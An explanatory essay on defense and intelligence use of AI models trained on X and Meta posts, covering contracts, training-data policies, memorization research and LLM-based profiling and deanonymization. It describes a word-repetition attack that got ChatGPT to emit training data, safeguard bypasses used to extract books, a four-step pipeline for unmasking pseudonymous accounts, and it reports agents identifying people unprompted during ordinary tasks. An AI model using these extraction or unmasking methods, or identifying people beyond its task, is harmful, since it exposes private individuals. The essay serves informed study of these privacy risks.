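# Military and intelligence use of AI models trained on consumer social media data

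## The companies, their data and their government customers

Some companies that run large social platforms train AI models on users' posts and supply those models to armed forces and intelligence agencies. The main example is Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which owns X (formerly Twitter) and sells a version of its Grok models to the US Department of Defense. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also lets American and allied defense users run its Llama models. The concern is that government analysts could use these models to learn what people wrote, whom they know, or traits they never disclosed. The opposing view is that the government is getting a general-purpose tool that happened to be trained on many posts, and that an agency has easier ways to get data on a particular person.

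### From posts to a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its output depends on its weights, the numbers inside it. A large model has many billions of weights, which start out random. During training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the function, checks how much probability it gave to the token that came next, and adjusts each weight slightly to raise that probability. After trillions of these corrections, the function continues text well. Further training on sample answers and on ratings of its output turns it into an assistant.

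Anyone with a trained model's weights file and enough hardware can run the model without the training text or a connection to its maker. A post used in training remains in the model only through its effect on the weights, which is usually tiny. How much of the post anyone can recover from the model has to be measured.

Besides text, a platform holds a social graph, the record of who follows, messages, replies to or shares groups with whom. It can provide information even about people who write nothing.

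Claims about finding people in such data usually consist of two numbers, precision and recall. Suppose 50 of 1,000 accounts belong to the people an analyst is looking for, and a system flags 80 accounts, 40 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are correct, here 40 of 80, or 50%. Recall is the share of the accounts sought that the system flagged, here 40 of 50, or 80%. A vendor can advertise the 80% recall without mentioning that half of the flagged accounts belong to other people.

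### Who owns what

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, later renamed it X, and founded xAI in 2023. xAI acquired X on March 28, 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI on February 2, 2026. Both dates appear in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on June 3, days before its initial public offering. SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82% of the votes after the offering. Musk therefore controls the social platform, the AI laboratory and the government contractor. Law or contract may forbid moving data between them, but none has an independent owner who could block it.

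xAI and its government product have each had several names. The company became SpaceXAI in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October, Musk announced that it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to September refers to "SI products" and discloses that the company is evaluating a combination with Tesla, Musk's car maker. xAI introduced the government product in July 2025 as Grok for Government, the June prospectus lists an offering called "xAI Gov", and SpaceX now sells the product to the Pentagon as Starshield AI's Grok for Government. The prospectus still describes Starshield as a secure satellite network for government customers. xAI is the least confusing name for the laboratory.

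SpaceX reports that X and Grok together had about 550 million monthly active users at the end of March 2026, up from 520 million three months earlier. Social Media Today mistakenly reported the 550 million as the figure for X alone. The total includes anyone with a registered account who used either service at least once in thirty days, and the company tries not to count people twice if they used both. About 117 million of the total used Grok's AI features. The other 433 million or so, nearly four in five, did not, and most of them presumably think of X only as a social network.

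SpaceX reports about 350 million posts a day, but that count includes replies, reposts, quotes, media and users' interactions with Grok, and it can include posts written by AI systems. People therefore write fewer than 350 million new posts a day, perhaps far fewer, though Social Media Today found no breakdown.

SpaceX describes X as a "foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI products and tells investors that Grok's direct access to the platform sets it apart from competitors. These claims are good evidence that the company intends to use X's data for its models, but they are promotional and don't reliably show how much the data improves the models.

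### The contracts

xAI's main line of work for the Department of Defense (which has styled itself the Department of War since September 2025) began in July 2025. The department's Chief Digital and AI Office awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. According to Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, the money was for "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a task over many steps instead of answering single questions. The office did not name the missions, though the department had already expressed interest in using AI for intelligence analysis, campaigning, logistics and data collection. The award also came soon after an update had led Grok to produce racist and antisemitic comments, which evidently did not put the buyer off.

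The $200 million is a ceiling. Even if the department had paid all of it within a year, it would have equaled about 6% of the $3.2 billion that SpaceX reports as 2025 revenue for its AI segment, which includes X. The segment had an operating loss of $6.4 billion that year. On these figures, defense work does not fund the laboratory, though it may matter to xAI for prestige or for what it leads to.

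In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its internal portal for commercial AI models, with Google's Gemini as the first model. On December 22 it announced that Grok would follow. *Pentagon taps Musk's xAI to boost sensitive government workflows, support military operations* (Chu, 2025) gave early 2026 as the earliest date for the department's 3 million military and civilian personnel to get access, but Grok was not added until the end of August.

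In February 2026 xAI signed an agreement that let the military use Grok in classified systems, where Anthropic's Claude had until then been the only model. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* describes those systems as used for the most sensitive intelligence work, weapons development and battlefield operations. xAI accepted the "any lawful use" standard, under which the government may use a model for anything the law allows. Anthropic had refused that standard, and the government soon ended its contracts with the company.

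Grok arrived on GenAI.mil on August 31, 2026, together with OpenAI's ChatGPT. The Defense Department, using the name Department of War, said in its release that Grok was at Impact Level 5 (IL5), the Pentagon's cloud security level for sensitive unclassified information. The department listed routine uses: market research for equipment buyers, supply chain management for logisticians, and shared "playbooks" that store how a task is done. The release does not mention X, which is odd if access to X is the main thing that sets Grok apart.

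It is less clear what the portal may be used for. For *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*, the news site NOTUS asked whether ChatGPT's role there might include intelligence analysis, targeting or decisions about the use of force. An official replied that tools on GenAI.mil have IL5 certification but did not address those activities. Since May, the Pentagon has also been working separately to put commercial models on classified networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, for purposes that include situational awareness and warfighter decision-making. This operational system is a different deployment from the office assistant on GenAI.mil, so evidence about one is of little use in understanding the other.

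### Why the Pentagon buys from several companies

The official reason is to avoid "vendor lock", which means depending so heavily on one supplier that leaving becomes impractical. When the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic broke out, Claude was the only model on the classified systems, and defense officials admitted to Axios that replacing it would be very difficult. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 criticized earlier administrations for having "fostered dangerous dependencies on single vendors". At the August launch, an official repeated the point and said the department wanted long-term flexibility, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

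Officials also argue that the models have different strengths, so staff can choose the one that suits the job. The Air Force's Personnel Center wrote in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that users can now get "a first, second and third opinion". This argument is sensible, but a second opinion is most useful when the models make different mistakes, and models trained on much of the same public text may well make some of the same ones.

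The bargaining argument seems the stronger one. A department that can switch suppliers can more easily resist a supplier's demands over price or conditions of use. Grok could therefore be worth buying even if it were no better than its rivals and X's data added nothing that a soldier or a logistician needs.

### How much the government uses Grok

In a pollution case filed in April 2026, the NAACP, the American civil rights organization, alleged that xAI lacked the permits it needed for gas turbines that power the data centers behind Grok. On June 15 the government asked the court to dismiss the case and attached a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer, who called Grok's continued availability a matter of "paramount national security". Stanley said Grok was one of four proprietary models able to support national security applications, and one of three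 suitable for critical operations on Secret and Top Secret networks.

Stanley also tied Grok to the war with Iran, though two accounts of the statement differ slightly. The Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) states that Grok, working through the Maven targeting system, enabled US forces to strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury. In *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an Agence France-Presse story published by Space War, Stanley credits the 2,000 targets to Maven as a whole and separately praises Grok for "greatly increased operational efficiency".

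The difference matters because Maven is a large system that first ran on Claude, and the government acknowledged in March that it was still using Claude in the war. xAI had signed its agreement for classified systems only in February. Stanley's sworn statement is good evidence that Grok was used in Maven, but poor evidence of how many of those strikes depended on it, and it came from a department that was trying to keep Grok's power supply running. The quoted passages don't connect the choice of targets with data from X.

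Reuters found that the US government makes little use of Grok. The Pentagon's figures do not contradict this. In August it reported that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil, but that number covers the nine months before Grok and ChatGPT went live there, so those people were using Gemini. Both accounts could be right, since a model can be part of an important targeting system even if most government offices don't use it.

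### Meta's different road

Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama models without a sales contract by accepting a license. That license ruled out military use, but in November 2024 Meta made an exception for US defense and national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton. It soon extended the exception to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in September 2025 to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. Days before the November 2024 announcement, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built a military tool on an older Llama model despite the license's ban on military use.

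Whether the Llama models that Meta has opened to the military were trained on its own social media data depends on the version. Meta's documentation for Llama 3, the generation it was offering in late 2024 when it first opened the models to the military, stated that the training data included no Meta user data. For Llama 4, released in April 2025, Meta listed publicly shared Instagram and Facebook posts and people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant among the sources.

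Meta's present role is smaller and harder to see than xAI's. It was not among the four companies that won the July 2025 awards, and the three commercial model families on GenAI.mil after the August launch came from Google, OpenAI and SpaceX. Meta supplies model weights, which agencies and contractors can run on their own machines without Meta seeing the questions they ask.

### How platform data can reach an agency, and what flows back

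Platform data can reach an agency in three ways, and they differ in what they carry.

Model weights are one route by which social media data can reach a government agency. When an agency installs a model on a classified network with no link to the internet, it also installs whatever the model retained from the posts in its training data. The platform and the agency don't have to exchange anything further, and the platform's users would have no way of noticing. The retained content is old, imprecise and mixed with everything else in the training data.

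A model can also use live search, querying the platform when someone asks a question. The results are current and can be about a named account. This requires a working connection between the government's version of the model and the platform. The consumer version of Grok has one, and SpaceX advertises it.

Agencies can also obtain social media data without a model. A platform can sell data, including a firehose (a continuous feed of all or most public posts), to other firms that serve agencies. An agency can instead compel disclosure with a legal order, which can reach private messages and account records that no customer could buy. Claims about the added danger of supplying AI have to take this into account, because a model gives an agency that already holds the records only a better way to read them.

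Data also flows from governments to the companies. If the laboratory hosts the model, the prompts and documents that government staff enter pass through systems that it built and may operate. A prompt can be revealing even if it contains no secret document. For example, an analyst who asks for a summary of one person's public statements discloses that the government is interested in that person. If the laboratory's owner also runs the platform where the person posts, the disclosure goes to a company that holds the person's account.

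## What a model keeps of the posts it was trained on

What an agency could learn about an X or Facebook user from a model's weights alone depends on which posts the model was trained on and how much of them the weights retain.

### What X and Meta put into training

X's help page about Grok lists the data X may give xAI for training: public posts and their metadata (such as reposts and engagement), public profiles, public Spaces (live audio conversations), and whatever users type or speak to Grok on X, along with Grok's answers. This sharing is on by default, but users can turn it off. They can also protect their accounts, which keeps their posts out of both training and Grok's search results.

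Users who opt out still let xAI train on any conversation in which they rate one of Grok's answers with a thumbs up or down. Grok also still learns from their use of features it powers, such as recommendations. X doesn't offer to remove posts from a model that xAI has already trained, which in practice would require retraining it.

Direct messages are not on X's list, but X doesn't explicitly rule them out. Its privacy policy is broader than its help page. In 2024, the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright quoted a clause in the policy that let X train on "the information we collect". The policy as updated in May 2026 still has a clause on AI training, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms.

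The setting also covers companies other than xAI. Morris (2024) reported in Fortune that from November 15, 2024, X's policy would let "third-party collaborators" train on user data, as Reddit does by licensing its posts. X says it does not sell user data, which is consistent with paid licensing only if "sell" is defined narrowly.

Nobody outside xAI knows how much of Grok's training data comes from X. In July 2024 Thurrott, a technology news site, quoted X's help page as saying that Grok "has not been pre-trained on X data". Pre-training is the long first stage of training, which uses the largest body of text. The page no longer includes that line. xAI describes the pre-training data as primarily public information from the internet, which may or may not include X posts. In December 2025 Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI developers on disclosure, recorded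 no information from xAI about how it acquires data.

A California law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and xAI sued to stop it. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI appealed. CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law, wrote in its guide to the case, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, that it expected a ruling later in the year.

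Meta's general disclosure covers all the models it releases openly and names the same public posts and AI chats that it listed for Llama 4. Meta removes duplicates and de-identifies "certain data", but warns that the training sets may include names and other details that people share publicly. In the EU it uses only adults' posts, and it says in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that the purpose is for its AI to learn European languages and cultures.

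Meta does not train on private messages in Instagram, WhatsApp or Messenger, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, but a private message can still enter the training data if someone else shares it with Meta's AI. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, noted that Facebook's revised policy lets it record what other people tell Meta's AI about a user, including messages. Since Meta trains on AI chats, a friend who pastes in a private message and asks how to reply may have added it to the training data. Conversations with Muse, the personal assistant that Meta launched in 2026, also train Meta's models unless the user turns that off, according to Fried (2026) in *Meta's new motto*.

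Europeans can object to Meta's use of their posts, but PolitiFact found in November 2025 that Meta offered no opt-out, which matches the situation of users in the United States. A European's objection covers only their own account. According to Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, a photo or post about them on someone else's account can still be used for training unless that account's owner also objects.

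### The European cases

X and Meta have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads enforcement against them under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR allows a company to use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest in doing so, unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh that interest. Most of the dispute has been about whether training on public posts meets that test.

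X switched on its training setting on May 7, 2024. According to the Swiss regulator, the FDPIC, X said that the opt-out had been available since July 16. If users could not refuse before then, X could use their posts for ten weeks without giving them a choice. In August X faced at least nine privacy complaints, according to TechRadar's *Grok AI is under investigation in the EU over potential GDPR violations*, and the Irish Data Protection Commission took the company to court. The commission dropped the case in September after X agreed to permanently limit its use of Europeans' data. The agreement covered only posts that X had processed between May 7 and August 1, 2024, and left later training open.

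The Swiss regulator accepted the opt-out as sufficient in March 2025. On April 11, 2025, the Irish Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into whether X had trained Grok on Europeans' public posts lawfully and transparently. X could be fined up to 4% of its global revenue, according to Engadget's *Ireland's privacy regulator is investigating X's use of public data*. In February 2026, the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened a separate inquiry into sexualized images made with Grok, not the training data.

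Meta did better in Germany, where a consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne in May 2025 to stop it from training on public posts, days before the company planned to begin. The court refused. It found that Meta had a legitimate interest, and gave weight to the fact that Meta had announced the plan in 2024 and that users could object or make their posts private. It also accepted that the data would contain no unique identifiers such as users' names or email addresses. That finding seems to conflict with Meta's own warning about names, but both can be true if Meta removes the account holder's details and leaves the names that people write in their posts. The ruling came in summary proceedings, so it doesn't settle the question for a full trial.

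The newest dispute is about AI agents, programs that act for a user and may read that user's email and messages. In November 2026 X suspended training on information about other people that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, citing POLITICO, and Gerke's *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* both reported the suspension. On December 4 the Irish Data Protection Commission announced in *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools and AI model* (2026) that several companies, which it did not name, had planned to train on private messages reached through agents and had now committed not to. This commitment matters more than any opt-out setting to the other people in those conversations, since they had no account to opt out from.

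### How much a model can reproduce

Researchers usually measure memorization by trying to extract training text from a model. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) gave the definition that most later work builds on. Under that definition, a passage *s* from the training data is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the model, given the *k* tokens that came directly before *s* and always choosing the most probable next token, produces *s* exactly.

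They tested passages of 50 tokens on a family of open models, whose training data anyone can inspect, and found that three things raised the share of passages they could extract:

- **Model size.** A model ten times as large reproduced about 19 percentage points more of the test passages.
- **Repetition.** The more often a passage occurred in the training data, the more likely the model was to reproduce it.
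- **Prompt length.** With 50 tokens of context, a model with 6 billion weights reproduced 33% of the test passages. With 450 tokens it reproduced 65%.

All three relationships are roughly log-linear, so each doubling of model size, repetition or prompt length adds about the same number of percentage points. The 33% and 65% figures greatly overstate memorization of ordinary text because Carlini and colleagues deliberately included many heavily repeated passages in their test. They estimated that the 6-billion-weight model had memorized at least 1% of its whole training set.

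Commercial chatbots seemed safer for a time, because they are further trained as assistants to answer questions instead of continuing documents. Nasr, Carlini, Hayase and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, got around this by asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After many repetitions the model began producing other text, some of it copied from training data that the assistant training had hidden but not removed. For about $200 they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages, and some of the output included real people's contact details.

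More recent work has mostly used books. Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion weights. For 42% of the first Harry Potter book, the model had at least an even chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens word for word. It could reproduce far less of most of the books they tested, and almost nothing of many.

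In January 2026 Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues reported similar tests on commercial models in *Extracting books from production language models*. Grok 3 reproduced about 70% of the same book nearly verbatim, without any attempt to bypass its safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced about 96% after they bypassed its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 reached only 4% before refusing to continue. So at least one generation of Grok could reproduce a long text that had evidently appeared many times in its training data. This is poor evidence about posts, because most posts exist only once, while a famous novel is widely copied and quoted.

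### A viral joke and a broken boiler

Two posts might each be 40 tokens long. One is a joke that thousands of accounts copied word for word. The other is from a woman with 90 followers, who writes once that her boiler has failed again and that her brother Tom is driving over from Hull to fix it.

During training, each copy of a joke posted thousands of times adjusts the model's weights in much the same direction, and after enough copies the model completes the joke when someone types its opening words. A post about a boiler that appears only once makes one adjustment among trillions. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks*, found that models generate a passage that occurs ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurs once. If the boiler post had a one-in-ten-billion chance of appearing in a given output (an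 invented figure), ten copies would raise that chance to about one in ten million. The joke's thousands of copies would raise its probability much further, until it neared its ceiling.

Large models also have too little room to store all the text they train on. Morris, Sitawarin, Guo and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about 1.46 trillion bits, or 0.09 bits per training token. A 40-token post would get fewer than four bits on average, about enough to pick one option out of thirteen. The 3.6-bit estimate comes from much smaller models. Repeated text also takes far more than its share of the storage, which leaves even less for a post that appeared only once.

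An analyst who wanted the woman's post would also have trouble prompting the model for it. Extraction works best when the prompt contains the exact words that came before the passage, and the analyst would have those words only if they already had the post. A prompt such as "Our boiler has failed again" would get a fluent continuation that might even mention a brother, but the analyst couldn't tell from the output whether he was real. Nasr and colleagues could recognize training data in ChatGPT's output only by matching it against nine terabytes of web text they had collected. An agency with a comparable archive of X posts could search the archive instead.

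A model is more likely to memorize a phone number that a plumber or an activist puts at the end of 500 posts than one that someone posts once. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues (2021) recovered strings from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that occurred in only one training document, but some of them occurred many times within it. Companies can reduce this risk by removing duplicates before training, as Meta says it does. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito, Nystrom and colleagues (2021) found that models trained on deduplicated text emitted memorized passages about ten times less often. Deduplication doesn't catch a phone number that follows different words each time, unless the filter also looks for personal details.

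Prominent people are at risk in a different way, because many others write about them. A model can learn a fact about a senator from thousands of differently worded posts without memorizing any of them. Kandpal, Deng, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents were relevant to each question in a trivia test. A model with 176 billion weights correctly answered 25% of the questions that had about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000. Newer models retain more facts, but I see no reason for the pattern to disappear, and under it a model retains the least about people whom nobody discusses.

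### Testing whether a post was in the training data

Membership inference is an attempt to tell, from a model's output, whether its developer trained it on a particular text. Training raises the probability a model gives to the text it is trained on, so the usual method is to measure the probability the model gives to a post and label the post a training example if that probability passes a threshold. This method can mislabel posts because a commonplace post ("happy birthday, have a great day") gets a high probability whether or not it was in the training data, and an unusual one may get a low probability even if it was.

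Tests of whether a given text was in a model's training data give weak results on large models. Duan, Suri, Mireshghallah and colleagues tried several on open models with up to 12 billion weights and found that they barely beat guessing in most settings (*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, 2024). Hayes, Shumailov, Choquette-Choo and colleagues used a much stronger test that takes more computation (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). They trained many reference models, some with a given text and some without it, and compared the scores. In realistic conditions the test still scored below 0.7. This score is the chance that the test ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

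This weakness matters little to an intelligence agency, because an analyst must already have the post to run the test, and a positive result would show only that the post was in the training data. It mainly hurts users and regulators. An X user who opted out of training and suspects that xAI used their posts anyway cannot reliably prove it from the model, so they depend on what the company discloses.

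### What training on posts gives in general

A model can learn things from millions of posts that it couldn't learn from any single one, including slang, abbreviations, dialect spellings, the in-jokes and vocabulary of particular communities, and the events people were discussing. Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen (2020) trained a small model, *BERTweet*, on 850 million English tweets. It beat comparable models trained on general text at recognizing names and judging sentiment in tweets. That ability could help an analyst who has to read thousands of posts by militia supporters or teenagers, even if the model retained nothing about the people whose posts it was trained on.

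A model's knowledge of events goes out of date. For *TimeLMs*, Loureiro, Barbieri, Neves and colleagues (2022) trained a new version of a Twitter model every three months and found that older versions did worse on newer tweets. A model on a classified network has the same problem until the supplier sends new weights.

Training on posts can also make a model worse. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, Xing, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2025) further trained existing models on mixtures of ordinary text and "junk" posts from X, including short posts with high engagement. As the share of junk rose from zero to 100%, the score on a science reasoning test fell from 74.9 to 57.2. xAI presumably filters its training data, and the experiment used much smaller models than Grok, but the result is a reason to doubt that more posts always mean a better product. A large archive of X posts is probably more useful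 for understanding how people write online than for the work that most GenAI.mil users do.

### The Unit 8200 model

The closest known military case involves private communications instead of public posts. In March 2025, a joint investigation by Davies and Abraham for the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had been building its own large language model. The unit trained it on large volumes of phone calls and text messages it had intercepted in the occupied Palestinian territories. The work sped up after the Gaza war began in October 2023, and the model was still in training in the second half of 2024.

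The unit wanted a system like ChatGPT that could answer questions about the people it was monitoring and draw conclusions from the mass of intercepted material. It needed the intercepts partly because most Arabic text on the internet is in the formal written standard, while people on the phone speak dialects. A former military intelligence technologist who had worked on the project described it publicly at a conference in 2024, and spoke of trying to collect all the Arabic data the Israeli state had ever had.

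The reason for using intercepts was thus close to the one X and Meta give for training on posts, which is to get a model that understands how people really talk. But people who post publicly on X at least know that strangers can read their posts, and some can opt out of the training. Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 recorded had no say, and the material included conversations they had every reason to think were private.

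Davies and Abraham could not establish whether the unit had deployed the model, and no one has published its size or error rate. It is also unclear whether the model was meant to answer questions about a person from its weights or by searching the intercepts. The results on memorization suggest that searching would work far better, and the unit holds the recordings, so it has no need to rely on the weights. If it did, the model could give an analyst an invented detail about a real person, worded as confidently as a true one.

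## Inferring traits and identities from what people write

Attribute inference means working out a trait a person did not state, such as home town, age or religion, from other data about them. An analyst can do this by pasting someone's posts into a prompt and asking what they reveal about the writer. Because the model relies on its general knowledge, this works even on new posts by people who appear nowhere in the training data.

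### Three harmless posts

Suppose a pseudonymous account posted these three (invented) messages over the course of a year:

- "Goose Fair this week, so the tram will be rammed until Sunday."
- "We were the first year to get numbers instead of letters for maths and English. Nobody could tell us if a 5 was good."
- "Fourth night in a row. Drug round ran late, then handover ran late."

None of them names a city, an age or a job. But Nottingham has trams and a Goose Fair every autumn, while Tavistock in Devon, which also has a Goose Fair, has no trams. England switched its maths and English GCSEs, the exams pupils usually take at 15 or 16, from letter grades to numbers in 2017. The writer was therefore almost certainly born between September 2000 and August 2001, and is 25 or 26 in December 2026. Drug rounds, night shifts and handovers suggest a hospital nurse, though a nurse in a care home might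 write the same thing.

An attacker can infer personal traits from someone's writing with very little work. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) put a person's texts between fixed opening and closing instructions, and the model returned a list of traits with a guess for each. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) defines the attacker's goal as the highest average accuracy over all users and traits. The attacker changes only the wording of the prompt, not the model's weights.

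Older profiling systems needed labeled examples for every trait. In a 2018 competition to infer the gender of Twitter users from 100 tweets each, the best text-only system for English learned from 3,000 labeled accounts and got 82.2% right. Staab and colleagues found that GPT-4 got 90.2% right on a similar sample without any such training, though they could not use the competition's own test accounts.

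### How accurate the guesses are

Staab and colleagues made the first broad measurement of how well large language models infer personal traits from text. They collected 5,814 comments written by 520 Reddit users between 2012 and early 2016, and labeled eight traits by hand: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They gave the comments to nine models. In one typical example, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 gives the location as Melbourne, where drivers make such turns.

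GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels, and one of its first three guesses was right for 95.2%. It did best on sex (97.8%) and place of birth (92.7%), reached 86.2% on location, and did worst on income (62.5%). Unlike GPT-4, the human labelers could use search engines and see which Reddit forum each comment came from. Labeling took them about 112 hours, whereas GPT-4 needed 5 to 20 seconds a profile. Staab and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 was about 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster.

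The 85.5% accuracy figure covers only about a quarter of what an analyst might ask. Eight traits for 520 people make 4,160 possible answers, and the labelers were reasonably certain of only 1,066, which are answers a human reader could also work out. The text also came from forums where people tend to talk about themselves. The labels are the researchers' own judgments, since nobody asked the Reddit users. When two labelers were both reasonably certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 labels. GPT-4 matched 92.7% of those 222, so some of its apparent errors may have been the labelers' mistakes.

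Later work mostly made the process more automatic. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li, Ding and colleagues (2025) divided the job among several cooperating agents, including one that decides which kinds of personal detail to look for and another that picks out the relevant posts. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) showed that some models could visit X profiles themselves and guess their owners' traits. Accuracy varied widely. In the part of the test that used survey data, the models got political orientation wrong most often, which is a reason for caution because political views are among the things a security agency would most like to know.

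### From a profile to a name

Deanonymization means linking a pseudonymous account to a real person or to another account of the same person. It mostly consists of collecting personal details and finding who fits them all. For example, Nottingham probably has a few hundred nurses aged 25 or 26, but one more post, about a half marathon or a sister's wedding, might narrow them to one. Latanya Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, sex and date of birth are enough to single out 87% of Americans.

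Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built a system that does this for thousands of people at once. Suppose it starts with a named nurse's LinkedIn page and looks for the same person's pseudonymous account among many. It takes four steps:

1. Extract. A model condenses each account's posts into a short profile, such as "nurse, works nights, Nottingham, mid-twenties". It also summarizes the LinkedIn page.
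2. Search. An embedding model turns each profile into a long list of numbers, chosen so that similar descriptions get similar lists. The system picks the 100 accounts whose lists are closest to the nurse's.
3. Reason. One model reads those 100 profiles and picks the likeliest, or none. A stronger model then checks that pair in more detail.
4. Calibrate. The stronger model states how confident it is, and the system reports only matches above a chosen threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

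In the main experiment, Grok 4.1 Fast made the first selection and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 checked it. So a Grok model has already helped unmask accounts in a published test, though not accounts on X.

That experiment tried to link 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, from a pool of about 89,000. Lermen and colleagues compared their language-model system with an older technique that Narayanan and Shmatikov had used to match supposedly anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. The older method reduced each person to 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as employers and programming languages, and scored two profiles by how many they shared, with rare attributes counting for more. At 99% precision, it found 0.1% of the true matches, while the language-model system found 45.1%, or about 445 people, with four or five false matches. Without the reasoning step, the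 system's search found 4.4%, so most of the gain came from having a model read the candidates closely.

The other two datasets came from Reddit, where the researchers split each person's history in two and tried to match the parts. In the harder test, they separated what 9,781 people wrote in the main film forum from what they wrote in five smaller ones, and kept only the film reviews. Recall at 99% precision was 2.8%. Recall was much higher for people who had written more. At 90% precision, the system found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

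In the remaining test, they split 5,000 users' comments by date, with a year's gap between the halves, and hid the later halves among 10,000 candidates. Here the system ranked its proposed matches in a tournament, with a model repeatedly comparing two and choosing the more plausible. It correctly matched about a third of the users at 99% precision.

A larger pool makes the search harder, but not dramatically. These are the recall figures for the LinkedIn test at 90% precision:

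| Candidate accounts | Search only | Search and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.6% | 68.3% |
| 10,000 | 40.3% | 63.2% |
| 89,000 | 26.6% | 55.2% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 12.1% | 45.1% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 0% | 27.4% |

The last row extends a straight line more than a thousandfold beyond the data, so it is little more than a guess. At 99% precision, the same analysis gives 33.0% recall for the full pool, compared with 45.1% in the main result, and the paper does not explain the difference. The 45.1% figure is best treated as the upper end.

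All these people were probably easier to find than someone who is trying to hide. The Hacker News users had linked to their LinkedIn page on their profile, which is how the researchers knew the right answers. A model then removed names, handles and links but left in employers, cities and colleagues' names. The Reddit users had written both halves under one account and had no reason to sound like two people. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may be too high for these reasons. They argue that the share of false matches should carry over to other users, because a well-calibrated system should not guess wrongly more often. This is plausible but untested for people who plant false details.

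Most of the tests also assumed that every person sought had an account in the pool. Lermen and colleagues calculated that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, the system would still find about 9% of those matches in the dated Reddit comments, at 90% precision. To stay that precise, it could wrongly match only about one in a million people who have no account in the pool. The researchers tested 5,000 such people, too few to establish a rate that low even if the system made no errors, so the 9% figure is weak evidence about a search of a whole platform.

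They also tried a simpler method, giving an AI agent a web search tool and an anonymized description of a Hacker News user. The agent correctly named 226 of 338 users and got 25 wrong, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user.

Later work has found the same ability in other settings. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that agents identified 79.2% of people in the sparsest version of the Netflix data, compared with 56.0% for a classical method. The agents also sometimes identified people during ordinary tasks without being asked to.

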